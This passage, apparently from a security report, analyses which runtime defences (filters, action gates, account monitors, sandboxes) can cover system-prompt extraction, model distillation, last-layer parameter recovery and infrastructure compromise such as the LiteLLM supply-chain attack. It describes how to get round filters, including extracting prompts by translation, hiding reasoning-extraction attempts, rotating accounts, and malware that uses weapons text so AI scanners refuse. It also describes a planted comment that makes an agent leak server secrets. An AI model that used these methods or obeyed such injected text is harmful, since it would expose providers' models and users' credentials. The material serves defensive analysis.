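One message may be enough to extract a system prompt. Suppose the shop instructs its refund agent to offer a 10-euro voucher before agreeing to a refund. A customer asks the agent to translate everything above their message into Dutch, reads the voucher rule, and turns down the voucher.

A filter is more likely to stop system prompt extraction than distillation, because the operator can give it the prompt to protect. The filter can then block any reply that repeats a sentence from the prompt. A translation or a reply with one word per line still gets past this check, so the filter makes extraction harder but does not prevent it.

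OWASP advises assuming that anything inserted into the prompt can come out in the reply, and inserting only what the user has a right to see. For the shop, this means keeping passwords and other customers' details out of the system prompt, and enforcing the refund limit in the action gate, where it holds even if every customer knows it. The shop can then claim to contain the damage from a leaked system prompt. An intruder could also steal the prompt from the server that stores it, and no check on replies would prevent that.

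An attacker needs far fewer replies to extract training data than to copy a model by distillation. One reply can expose somebody's home address, but one good answer about spreadsheets does almost nothing to improve a rival's model. Lee puts the two attacks in separate classes for this kind of reason. A detector that misses data extraction lets personal information or hidden instructions leak, while one that misses distillation lets a competitor sell the provider's capabilities.

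### Distillation campaigns

Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The practice becomes an attack when someone does it to another company's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. It attributes 16 million exchanges to them through some 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account.

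Anthropic gives an example of the kind of prompt these accounts used, an instruction for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights based on real data, with complete reasoning. Many honest users might write something similar. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

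A filter that checks one message at a time cannot detect the attack from such a prompt, because the evidence of the campaign is in other people's messages. The filter therefore fails the first coverage condition, which requires it to observe the attack. Distillation is a property of many sessions together, much like the policies on sets of runs that a monitor of single runs cannot enforce. Blocking the prompt anyway would mean refusing honest analysts.

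The provider has more evidence. According to Anthropic, the accounts in DeepSeek's campaign shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the coordination harder to detect. Anthropic identified Moonshot from request metadata that matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

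These companies reached Claude through proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

The campaigns grew after February. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over nine times the February total for all three companies. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The averages below come from dividing Anthropic's figures.

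| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February disclosure | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 in a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 a day |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 a day |

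An account that sends six requests a day looks like a light user. Moonshot's requests also had no artificial wording for a detector to find, because real customers had written them. Anthropic says these customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi, while Moonshot secretly forwarded their questions to Claude, showed them the replies and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

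A company can also buy transcripts, in which case it never sends the provider a query. According to Anthropic, some proxy operators save their users' conversations with Claude and sell them. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) adds that companies have bought logs of conversations from legitimate accounts, which makes the practice hard to stop altogether.

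The US government has made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes how they spread their requests over several providers and platforms, so that no single one can detect the whole campaign. If one route is blocked, their software switches to another. Tom's Hardware reports that China has publicly rejected the accusations. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its logs, but such campaigns are equally hard to filter whoever runs them.

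### Requests for hidden reasoning

Some distillers do send messages that a filter can recognise. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the provider shows users only a summary. The full reasoning makes especially good training data, and few honest customers need it, so requests for it stand out.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini models. The prompts included an instruction to write the model's "thinking content" in the user's language. The questions covered so many tasks that Google thought the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

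Anthropic's interface withheld Claude's raw reasoning and returned a coded reference to it, called a thinking signature, which let Claude pick up the same reasoning later in the conversation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Claude's defences rejected the vast majority, but some worked, and the company used those techniques in a larger attack. This is another case of the adaptation problem, because an attacker needs only a few successes to build on.

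Anthropic announced stronger defences in October 2026. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists controls on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. The charges are a sensible answer to an attacker who tries thousands of variations, because each blocked query costs the attacker money. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that distillers harvest about 90% to 99% less data. The system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

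These are Anthropic's own estimates, and a company can only count the extraction it recognises. The Straits Times describes the improvement as a fall in the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which leaves the final answers available for training. A 90% cut may also leave a lot of training data. A tenth of Alibaba's campaign would still be about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as in the whole February disclosure, and Anthropic's research found that distillation can significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The evidence supports a claim to contain distillation of Claude's reasoning, but not to prevent distillation.

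### The last-layer attack

Parameter recovery is a more exact kind of theft. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues calculated the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models from the numbers OpenAI's interface returned. Providers have since changed their interfaces, so the attack is mainly of historical interest, but those changes are the best example of a runtime measure that worked against extraction.

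A language model chooses each token by scoring every token in its vocabulary. It first condenses the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state, whose length is the model's hidden width. The last layer then converts the hidden state into one score per token. A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden width of only a few thousand, so most of the scores are determined by the others.

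A toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of 2. If the hidden state is (a, b), the last layer produces the scores a, b, a + b and 2a − b. The attacker sends three prompts and receives only the scores.

| Prompt | Hidden state, unknown to the attacker | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Second | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Third | (4, 3) | 4, 3, 7, 5 |

The third list of scores is the sum of the first two. The scores for any further prompt will also be a multiple of the first list plus a multiple of the second, because two numbers determine all the scores. The attacker can conclude that the hidden width is 2 without learning anything else about the model.

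The same calculation works for a real model. Let W be the last layer, H a table with the hidden state for each prompt in its own column, and Q the table of scores that the attacker collects. Then

Q = W × H.

If the attacker sends more prompts than the hidden width h, normally only h of the columns in Q will be independent. Rounding errors obscure this slightly, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how much each independent direction contributes to Q. The contributions drop sharply after the first h, which reveals the width.

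The decomposition also gives the last layer, up to a linear change. For any invertible h × h table G,

W × H = (W × G) × (G⁻¹ × H),

so the attacker can recover W × G but cannot tell which G is involved. In the toy model, for example, doubling every hidden state and halving every number in the last layer would produce exactly the same scores.

The interface returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to make chosen tokens more likely. Carlini and colleagues raised a few tokens at a time until they appeared in the list, corrected for the bias, and repeated this across the vocabulary to get all the scores. They recovered the last layers of the models ada and babbage for under 20 dollars and found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost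 under 2,000 dollars. The last layer alone is far from a working copy, because all the earlier layers remain unknown.

As one remedy, Carlini and colleagues proposed refusing requests that both use the bias setting and ask for probabilities. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack. This kind of change meets the coverage conditions better than a filter does. The rule applies to every request, so the provider does not have to recognise an attacker, and rewording a prompt does not recover the withheld probabilities.

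This defence took a feature away from developers who used both settings for honest purposes. It also blocks only one method of attack. Carlini and colleagues described a slower version that needs no probabilities, in which the attacker adjusts the bias repeatedly and watches for the point where the model's chosen token changes. Removing scores also has little effect on distillation, which needs only ordinary text. A provider should therefore say which outputs and settings it has removed, and which attacks depended on them.

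### A detector tested on simulated customers

Providers have to keep ordinary text available, so their main defence against distillation is an account monitor. There is little public evidence on how well these monitors work. Lee found no public set of real traffic with attacks labelled, and suggests that providers do not release one because it would reveal how much they missed, create legal risks and show attackers which behaviour gets them detected. Lee therefore simulated the traffic of an imaginary provider.

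A distillation campaign in the simulation uses about 12 accounts on average. The accounts first behave like casual users, then test the model, then harvest answers for about a month. If the provider suspends some of them, a skilled attacker can shift the work to the others. The campaign succeeds once it covers 80% of the subject the attacker wants to copy, and it stops if the provider suspends 70% of the accounts.

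During the harvest, a distillation account sends about as many requests as a heavy but honest user, and they look equally harmless to a safety filter. In Lee's settings, the attacker sends about 132 requests a day (four sessions of 33) and the honest user about 125 (five sessions of 25). But the attacker's requests arrive at more regular intervals, resemble one another more closely, move through new topics faster and come almost entirely through the API.

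Lee trained a detector on features like these, including each account's activity over the previous seven days and signs that accounts shared devices or network addresses. The detector labels each session as harmless or as one of eight kinds of attack. Lee scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks caught) across all alarm thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1.

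| Labels used to mark the detector's answers | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| The truth, which only the simulator knows | 0.993 |
| Verdicts from investigations, mostly reliable but late | 0.609 |
| The records a real team would usually have | 0.313 |

The detector is the same in all three rows, so the gap comes from the labels. In the simulation, investigators ever identify only 10% of distillation sessions, and half of those identifications take more than about 90 days. The team's ordinary records also contain honest accounts it suspended by mistake. If the detector flags ten real attackers and the team has identified only four of them, the team would wrongly count the other six as false alarms.

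Lee concludes that companies may seriously underestimate their detectors if they test them against such records. This is correct in the simulation, where the truth is known, but a real company with a score of 0.313 could not tell whether its labels, its detector, or both were poor.

The score of 0.993 is also only partly relevant to model extraction, because it measures how well the detector separates attacks of all kinds from honest use. For identifying distillation, the detector's score against the truth was 0.794. When Lee had the detector choose the most likely label for each session, it almost never chose distillation, because harmless sessions are much more common. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of attack largely corrected this.

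Attacks are probably harder to detect in real traffic, because Lee wrote the simulation using the same clues that the detector relies on. Lee acknowledges that this may make the result partly circular. Even with true labels, the detector would inconvenience many honest users. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, it catches 99.3% of attacks, but about 23% of its alarms are false, which is about 970 false alarms per 100,000 sessions.

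### A theoretical limit on watching queries

Even a better detector might fail against an attacker who designs queries to look like an honest user's. Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, proves that some attackers can do this whatever statistical test the defender uses.

Karchmer considers defences that study a customer's queries and decide whether to keep answering. A good defence is complete, meaning honest customers can use the model freely, and sound, meaning it stops attackers before they can reconstruct the model. Karchmer proves that no efficient defence of this kind can be both for models as simple as a moderately sized decision tree.

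The proof uses a technique called covert learning. The attacker disguises useful queries so that, as a group, they look like the random queries of an honest customer, then uses a secret to work out the model from the answers. Anyone who could tell the disguised queries from honest ones could also solve a problem called learning parity with noise, which means solving a set of yes-or-no equations when some of the given answers are wrong. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that no efficient program can do this, and the theorem depends on a strong version of that assumption.

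The theorem also requires that the defence run efficiently and that honest queries follow a pattern the attacker can imitate. It rules out a general guarantee for defences that only examine queries, but its proof does not provide a way to copy Claude undetected, because decision trees are much simpler than language models. The theorem does not apply if a provider uses other evidence, such as payment details or shared devices, or changes what the interface returns. A provider can also cap the number of queries, but this turns away honest customers who need more.

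### Rate limits, identity checks and honest customers

A rate limit alone would have done little against the campaigns in the February disclosure. With a limit of 100 requests a day per account, 24,000 accounts could still have collected 16 million exchanges in a week. The same limit would stop the honest heavy user in Lee's simulation, who sends 125. Limits become more useful when accounts are hard to get, because the attacker then has to pay for each extra one.

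Identity checks are meant to make accounts harder to get. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because attackers exploited those routes most often. The stricter checks burden students and small companies, who may have the least paperwork to show. Even thorough checks can fail completely against an attacker who uses access keys stolen from a legitimate company, as Anthropic says proxy services often do.

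The extra cost may not deter a large company either. If stricter checks added 10 dollars to the cost of each fake account, 24,000 accounts would cost another 240,000 dollars. DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost was 5.6 million dollars, which the NSA, CISA and FBI call misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. A rival that saves millions by copying could easily afford the accounts.

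An account monitor can combine weaker signs. The agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for subscriptions with far more usage than would be expected for their price. They also recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records to find campaigns spread among them. This would improve detection, but more companies would also receive honest customers' records.

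The most troubling recommendation is that providers subtly alter replies when they suspect distillation, to make the data less useful for training. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions defences that can lower the performance of a model trained on Gemini's answers. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest researcher may get worse answers and never find out why. Lee notes that a genuine researcher can resemble a distillation attacker, so this mistake is quite likely. A researcher who is refused or temporarily limited can at least complain. Attackers may also notice the alterations, since the agencies report that distillers test the quality of replies to detect countermeasures.

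These measures also cost providers revenue. The Tribune reports that Anthropic acknowledges turning away a significant amount. Banning a proxy account can cut off innocent people who bought access through the same reseller and may not have known that the account was fraudulent.

### The shop and the provider

The refund agent's owner should not claim to cover model extraction, because the model belongs to the provider. The provider can make that claim, since it controls what the interface returns and can compare activity across accounts, but it should state whether its monitor also covers access through cloud platforms and resellers.

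The shop still has a reason to stop strangers from using its agent to reach the model for free. Someone could send thousands of distillation prompts through the refund chat. The shop would pay for the replies, and the provider might suspend the shop's account along with the attacker's. Requiring customers to log in, capping messages per customer and refusing questions unrelated to the shop would all help. The shop could then claim to limit misuse of its account, a narrower claim than protecting the provider's model.

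An organisation that trained its own model and offered it to others would face the risk of extraction as a provider. Google Threat Intelligence Group advises organisations that provide models as a service to monitor for extraction, and gives the example of a competitor copying a model tuned for financial analysis.

Google Threat Intelligence Group also says that distillation does not typically put average users at risk. That is true when an attacker writes the prompts, but not when a company secretly forwards its own customers' conversations. Anthropic found names, email addresses and live passwords in such traffic. A shop should therefore ask its provider whether any other company receives its customers' messages.

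### What each runtime defence can claim

| Runtime defence | Distillation | Parameter recovery | System-prompt extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level filter | Exclude ordinary questions; may claim to block a measured share of requests for hidden reasoning | Exclude, because the attack uses numerical scores and the prompts can be harmless | May claim to make it harder, but not to prevent it |
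| Action gate | Exclude, because an answer requires no tool call | Exclude, for the same reason | May claim containment for limits that hold even when the attacker knows them |
| Account monitor | May claim to detect some campaigns and contain them by suspending accounts, on the routes it covers | May claim to detect unusual use of scores and settings, if tested on known attacks | May claim to detect repeated attempts, but one attempt can be enough |
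| Limits on what the interface accepts and returns | May claim to close a named route to hidden reasoning, but not to stop training on visible answers | May claim to prevent a named attack that needs the removed outputs or settings | Exclude, because the prompt can leak through ordinary text |

None of these defences can stop a rival from buying conversations that honest customers have already had with the model. The provider could sue the seller or the buyer, but a runtime defence could prevent the sale only by refusing to answer the honest customers' questions.

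## Infrastructure compromise

In an infrastructure compromise, the attacker controls the machines, software, credentials or networks on which the AI system runs. For example, a rival who can log in to the model provider's servers can copy the weight files without sending the model millions of questions. The attacker works beneath the runtime defence, such as in the operating system under the shop's gateway, or beside it, in an administrator's account or the system that builds the gateway's software. Even a filter that checks every prompt perfectly may never encounter such an attack.

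### Forms of infrastructure compromise

| Form | What the attacker gains | What the shop's filter receives |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Whatever the owner of the password or key may do | Nothing, if the attacker uses them elsewhere |
| Tampered software package | The permissions of the program that installs or runs it | Nothing |
| Flaw in model-serving software | Often control of the server and the conversations on it | The malicious request, if it comes through the gateway |
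| Leak between customers who share hardware or a cache | Parts of another customer's prompts or replies | Nothing that identifies the leak |
| Side channel | Clues about the model or its users, from response times or power consumption | Harmless questions, without the measurements |
| Altered weights | Control over how the model behaves | The altered model's replies |
| Stolen weights | A complete copy of the model | Nothing |

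Thieves use stolen credentials quickly. Lee cites the security company Pillar Security, whose decoy servers recorded about 972 attack sessions a day over 40 days, with nine minutes between an attacker obtaining a credential and first exploiting it. Changing keys every month would still leave a thief about two weeks on average to use a stolen key. A thief can also use somebody else's cloud account to run their own model, in which case commercial providers' account monitors receive no requests to examine. Google has observed suspected activity of this kind by a group with alleged links to China, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

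The program that loads a model and answers requests can have bugs, like any other software. If a bug lets an outsider run code on the server, the outsider may get both the weights and every customer's conversations. Flaws in the tools that administrators use can be just as dangerous. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that criminals planned to exploit a flaw in a popular administration tool on a large scale. The flaw let them skip the second step of a login, but they would still have needed a valid stolen password.

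Reading a long prompt takes a lot of computation, so serving software can store the intermediate results, known as the key-value (KV) cache, and reuse them for another prompt that starts with the same text. Customers of the same provider often share machines, and sometimes they share this cache. Lee lists leaks of the cache between customers among the attacks on serving infrastructure. For example, a bug might mix one customer's stored results into another's conversation.

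A shared cache can leak information even without a bug. Suppose a model needs three seconds to read a long contract but almost no time if the contract is already in the cache. A competitor who has a copy of the contract sends it to the provider and times the reply. A fast reply suggests that another customer sent the contract recently. The competitor gets only one clean measurement, because the test itself puts the contract in the cache.

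A text filter cannot detect this side channel, because the competitor's prompt is harmless and the information is in the timing. The provider can keep a separate cache for each customer, but must then repeat some calculations. Random delays are a weaker remedy when an attacker can measure repeatedly, because averaging 100 measurements cuts the random error to a tenth.

Stolen embeddings can also reveal more than their owner expects. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and many agents use them to search documents. OWASP warns that attackers can often turn embeddings back into text, and cites experiments that recovered 50% to 70% of the words in sentences and reproduced up to 92% of short texts exactly.

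Attackers have stolen whole models. SiliconANGLE reports that Google's investigators worked on several extortion cases in the second quarter of 2026 in which attackers had taken proprietary models, source code and prompts. One group stole a healthcare company's drug research and its own model, and threatened to publish both.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that connects a company's software to many model providers. Prompt-level filters run inside such gateways. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* explains that an operator can run a filter before, during or after each call to the model. An attack on the gateway therefore reaches the filter's trusted computing base.

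The attack began on 19 March 2026, when attackers compromised Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known flaws. They then spread to JavaScript packages and a scanner from the security company Checkmarx, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility.

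LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their own software. In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer describe three weaknesses that they believe let the attackers in:

1. Every step of the build process shared one environment.
2. The passwords for publishing new releases were permanently stored there as environment variables, settings that programs in the environment can read.
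3. The build process did not fix the version of Trivy it used, so it could pick up a compromised one.

The compromised scanner could therefore read the publishing passwords. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python software. They uploaded version 1.82.8 soon after. The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release process and did not change its public source code, so a developer who reviewed that code would have found nothing wrong.

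LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that both versions had malicious code in one of the gateway's own files. Schneier's *Python Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026) notes that version 1.82.8 included a second file that Python runs whenever it starts, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM. The malicious code looked for environment variables, cloud and database passwords, and keys for logging in to other servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an internet address that resembled LiteLLM's own. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), it could also spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of servers that a company manages together.

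FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. When users discussed it on LiteLLM's public page, somebody closed the discussion from the owner's account, and hundreds of bots flooded it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very probably taken over the account.

Sources differ on how long the packages were available and how often they were downloaded. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes, and *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. A company deciding whether to change its passwords should use the longer period, because LiteLLM itself advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check whether they were affected. The number of victims is probably well below the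 number of downloads, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

Many users were exposed because they automatically installed the newest version, as PyPI estimates 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations did. Some companies had LiteLLM only because other software they used depended on it. Of 2,337 packages that used LiteLLM, 88% had not restricted the version in a way that would have avoided the attack, according to Willison. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were safe because the image specified exact versions.

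Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups. It warns that intruders could also use a company's own AI systems to find and copy sensitive information. Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI companies, confirmed a breach. Nolan (2026) links the breach to LiteLLM in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Nolan reports that data was exposed and does not mention any being altered, but an intruder at such a supplier might be able to poison the data that supplier delivers.

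Trend Micro argues that the campaign did not specifically target AI and that LiteLLM was valuable because it held so many keys. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes the attackers as targeting AI environments. The attackers' later behaviour fits Google's description better. Since March, according to SiliconANGLE, they have published tampered copies of software that connects AI agents to tools, and have hidden files in folders that AI coding assistants read.

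### The same attack on the refund agent

Suppose the shop built its gateway on LiteLLM, and its server reinstalls the newest version at 11:00 UTC on 24 March. The malicious code runs when the gateway starts, before any customer writes a message. It reads the keys for the model provider and the filtering service and the password for the order database from the environment variables, and sends all three to the attacker within seconds. The filter keeps checking messages, and its reports look normal.

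The filter fails the first coverage condition because the theft does not appear in any text it receives. It also fails the third condition, that the attacker cannot disable or bypass the defence, because code running inside the gateway can change the filter's input or discard its output. This failure is worse because the shop can no longer rely on the filter against prompt injection either.

LiteLLM describes malware that stole credentials, not malware that interfered with filters. But an intruder with the gateway's permissions could easily interfere with them. One setting in LiteLLM excludes tool call results from the filter's checks, and another makes the filter record its verdicts without blocking anything. Both have legitimate uses, but either could let a planted comment reach the model.

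An intruder may not need to change any settings if the filter fails open, meaning that messages go through when it stops working. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes a filter that fails open by default, so an intruder could disable it by cutting its connection to the filtering service. According to LiteLLM, PromptGuard, another filter for the same gateway, blocks messages by default when it has an error. That is safer, but a broken connection would then stop the shop from answering its customers.

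If the action gate is part of the gateway, the intruder can change the 100-euro limit. The limit still holds if the gate runs on a separate server and the payment company's password is stored only there. The gate must also check the customer's login itself, because if it relies on the gateway to identify the customer, the intruder can request 90-euro refunds in any customer's name.

### The case for exclusion

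A runtime defence can reasonably exclude host compromise from the attacks it claims to cover, as Agentao and enclawed-oss do, because an intruder who controls the host can rewrite the defence.

The strongest objection to assuming that the host is uncompromised is that this assumption may fail more often than the defence does. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were using traditional supply-chain methods against the software around frontier models, and had not found breakthrough methods of bypassing the models' core security. A vendor that makes this assumption and tests its filter only against ingenious prompts may therefore be leaving out an easier attack than the ones it tests.

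Google's evidence does not show which attack is more common, because its reports draw on break-ins that its staff investigated and on misuse of its own models. A shop that lost 90 euros to a planted comment would probably not call in Google's investigators, and might never discover the attack. But the evidence does show that criminals are using the excluded attack.

A defence can also introduce risks. The gateway that the shop installs to filter its prompts brings in new suppliers and puts many keys in one place. A vendor can reasonably exclude theft of the shop's administrator password, which was a risk already, but it has much less excuse for excluding a tampered release of its own product, because the shop faces that risk only by using the product.

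The argument for treating infrastructure compromise as out of scope applies only to an intruder who controls the defence's own host. A well-designed system can limit what an attacker does with a single stolen key or from a neighbouring machine, so the argument does not justify excluding those attacks.

### Isolation, enclaves, signed builds and outside logs

*Isolation* means separating components so that control of one does not give control of the others. If the gate runs on its own server, the shop can claim that its refund limit holds even if an intruder controls the gateway. A network rule outside the gateway could also limit the gateway's connections to the few addresses it needs. Such a rule would have stopped the March malware from sending the stolen data to the imitation address, though a more careful attacker might have sent it through a permitted service. Dholakia and Jaff are applying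 the same principle to LiteLLM's build process by using separate environments for tests, security scans and publishing.

A *hardware enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area where the processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Many enclaves can also prove to an outsider which program they have loaded. This lets a provider claim that a dishonest administrator of the host cannot directly read the weights from memory or change the running code. OWASP recommends enclaves as a defence against some side channels, although researchers have found side channels in enclaves themselves.

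An enclave would have protected the tampered LiteLLM, version 1.82.8, from outside interference just as it would any other program, but it would not have made LiteLLM safe. The enclave's proof of what it loaded helps only if somebody compares the loaded program with an approved version and withholds secrets from it when the two differ.

*Signed builds* let users check where a release came from. Since the attack, LiteLLM has signed its Docker images with a tool called Cosign. Dholakia and Jaff want users to be able to recognise a malicious release even if an attacker has stolen the publishing passwords. PyPI recommends replacing permanent passwords with short-lived credentials and adding a record of how each release was published. A signature or a publishing record could have exposed the March upload, because the attackers skipped the normal release process.

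A signature does not help if the attacker is inside the build system. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) reports that the same group has since taken access tokens from the memory of running build systems and used them to publish tampered packages that passed automated trust checks. A vendor with signed builds can claim to protect against a stolen publishing password, but it still has to assume that its build system has not been compromised.

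Customers can also protect themselves when they install software. A lock file records the exact version and checksum of every package, so that a new release cannot be installed unnoticed. PyPI also suggests waiting, for example three days, before installing any new release. The group compromised another package, telnyx, in the same week as LiteLLM. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM within three hours and telnyx within four, so a three-day wait would have avoided both attacks. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, which PyPI advises companies to let through. Schneier calls such work on the software supply chain "really boring" but necessary.

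Waiting helps only if someone detects the malware in the meantime, and attackers have begun to interfere with detection too. According to SiliconANGLE, some later malware contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. The text was probably meant to make a language model scanning the file refuse to process it and so miss the malicious code underneath. This would not work against a scanner that treats a refusal as a failed check.

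*Outside logging* sends records to a system that the intruder does not control. It supports a claim of detection, since a network log could show the gateway contacting an unknown address. The log has to come from the network or another machine, because a gateway can send false entries as soon as it is compromised. Alerts also need their own route to the staff, because attackers can interfere with other channels, as they did with LiteLLM's public discussion. PyPI received 13 reports through its separate reporting channel.

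### Weight theft and the strength of the attacker

A claim to protect model weights has to specify the type of attacker, because measures that stop an amateur may not stop an intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2024) proposes five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Strongest attack the system could probably stop |
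|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations and similar institutions |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

The scale lets a company replace a vague promise of "strong security" with a specific claim that outsiders can question. A company that claims SL3, for example, is openly not claiming to withstand a determined intelligence service.

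Anthropic drew a similar line in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for a new model. The ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop attackers including criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically targeted the company. TeamPCP, a criminal group, would have been in scope. The exclusion matters in practice because a Chinese state group targets proprietary AI research at North American institutions, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

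One of Anthropic's ASL-3 measures limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Weight files are very large, so the limit gives staff time to notice a theft. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying a terabyte takes about eleven and a half days. Prompts and replies are small enough to pass under the limit. This runtime defence can claim to contain weight theft without reading any text, but only if the intruder does not control the machine that enforces the limit.

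Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around published risk reports and safety roadmaps. The 2025 exclusions come from the earlier version, so they may not describe Anthropic's current claims. The shop has no weights of its own to protect, but it can ask the provider which attackers its security is designed to stop.

### When a prompt turns the agent against its host

Sometimes an attack on the machine begins with a prompt. Suppose the shop lets its agent run commands on the server to resize customers' photographs of damaged goods. An attacker posts a comment under a help page instructing the agent to read the server's environment variables and send them to a web address. The prompt injection becomes an infrastructure compromise if the agent follows the instruction and the command works.

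A vendor therefore cannot exclude every attack that ends on the host. The comment passes through the filter and the command passes through the action gate, so either defence could stop the attack before the host is compromised. The exclusion should cover only what the attacker does after gaining control of the host.

OWASP treats a jailbreak mainly as a problem in the model's reasoning, and an agent escape as a failure to enforce limits in the infrastructure. In its eight-turn example, a conversation monitor raises a warning at turn five, and the sandbox blocks the command at turn eight. The monitor can be credited with detecting the jailbreak, and the sandbox with preventing the escape. The example illustrates a design and does not measure how often either defence would work.

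The shop's gate could allow the agent to run only the photo program, with the name of an uploaded file as its input. This would support the claim that the gate prevents the agent from running other programs through this tool, assuming the photo program has no flaw that a malicious image could exploit. The claim would be much weaker if the gate instead blocked a list of dangerous commands, because an attacker can write a short script that does the same thing without using those commands.

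If the photo program does have such a flaw, the shop could limit the damage by running the program in a sandbox, a closed environment that contains only the photograph, with no passwords and no network connection. Malicious code might still run there, but it couldn't steal passwords or send anything out. The sandbox should contain the attack as long as the operating system and hardware beneath it are sound.

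"Prevents agent escape" would still be too broad a claim, because OWASP also counts an agent's use of a permitted tool for a task outside its assignment as an escape. A sandbox around the photo program has no effect on the refund tool. If the gate has a reliable record of the current task, it could refuse refunds while the agent is answering a question about opening hours. But it would still allow the false 90-euro refund for a broken lamp, because that refund appears to belong to the task.

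Some attacks combine software and instructions from the start. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes malicious "skills", add-ons for the OpenClaw agent that contained hidden routines for running commands on the user's machine. OpenClaw's marketplace now scans each skill before users can install it. A gate inside OpenClaw could check the agent's own tool calls, but skill code that runs directly on the host can bypass the gate. A vendor that claims to control what an agent does should state whether add-ons run inside the sandbox.

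## Attacks that pass from one agent to another

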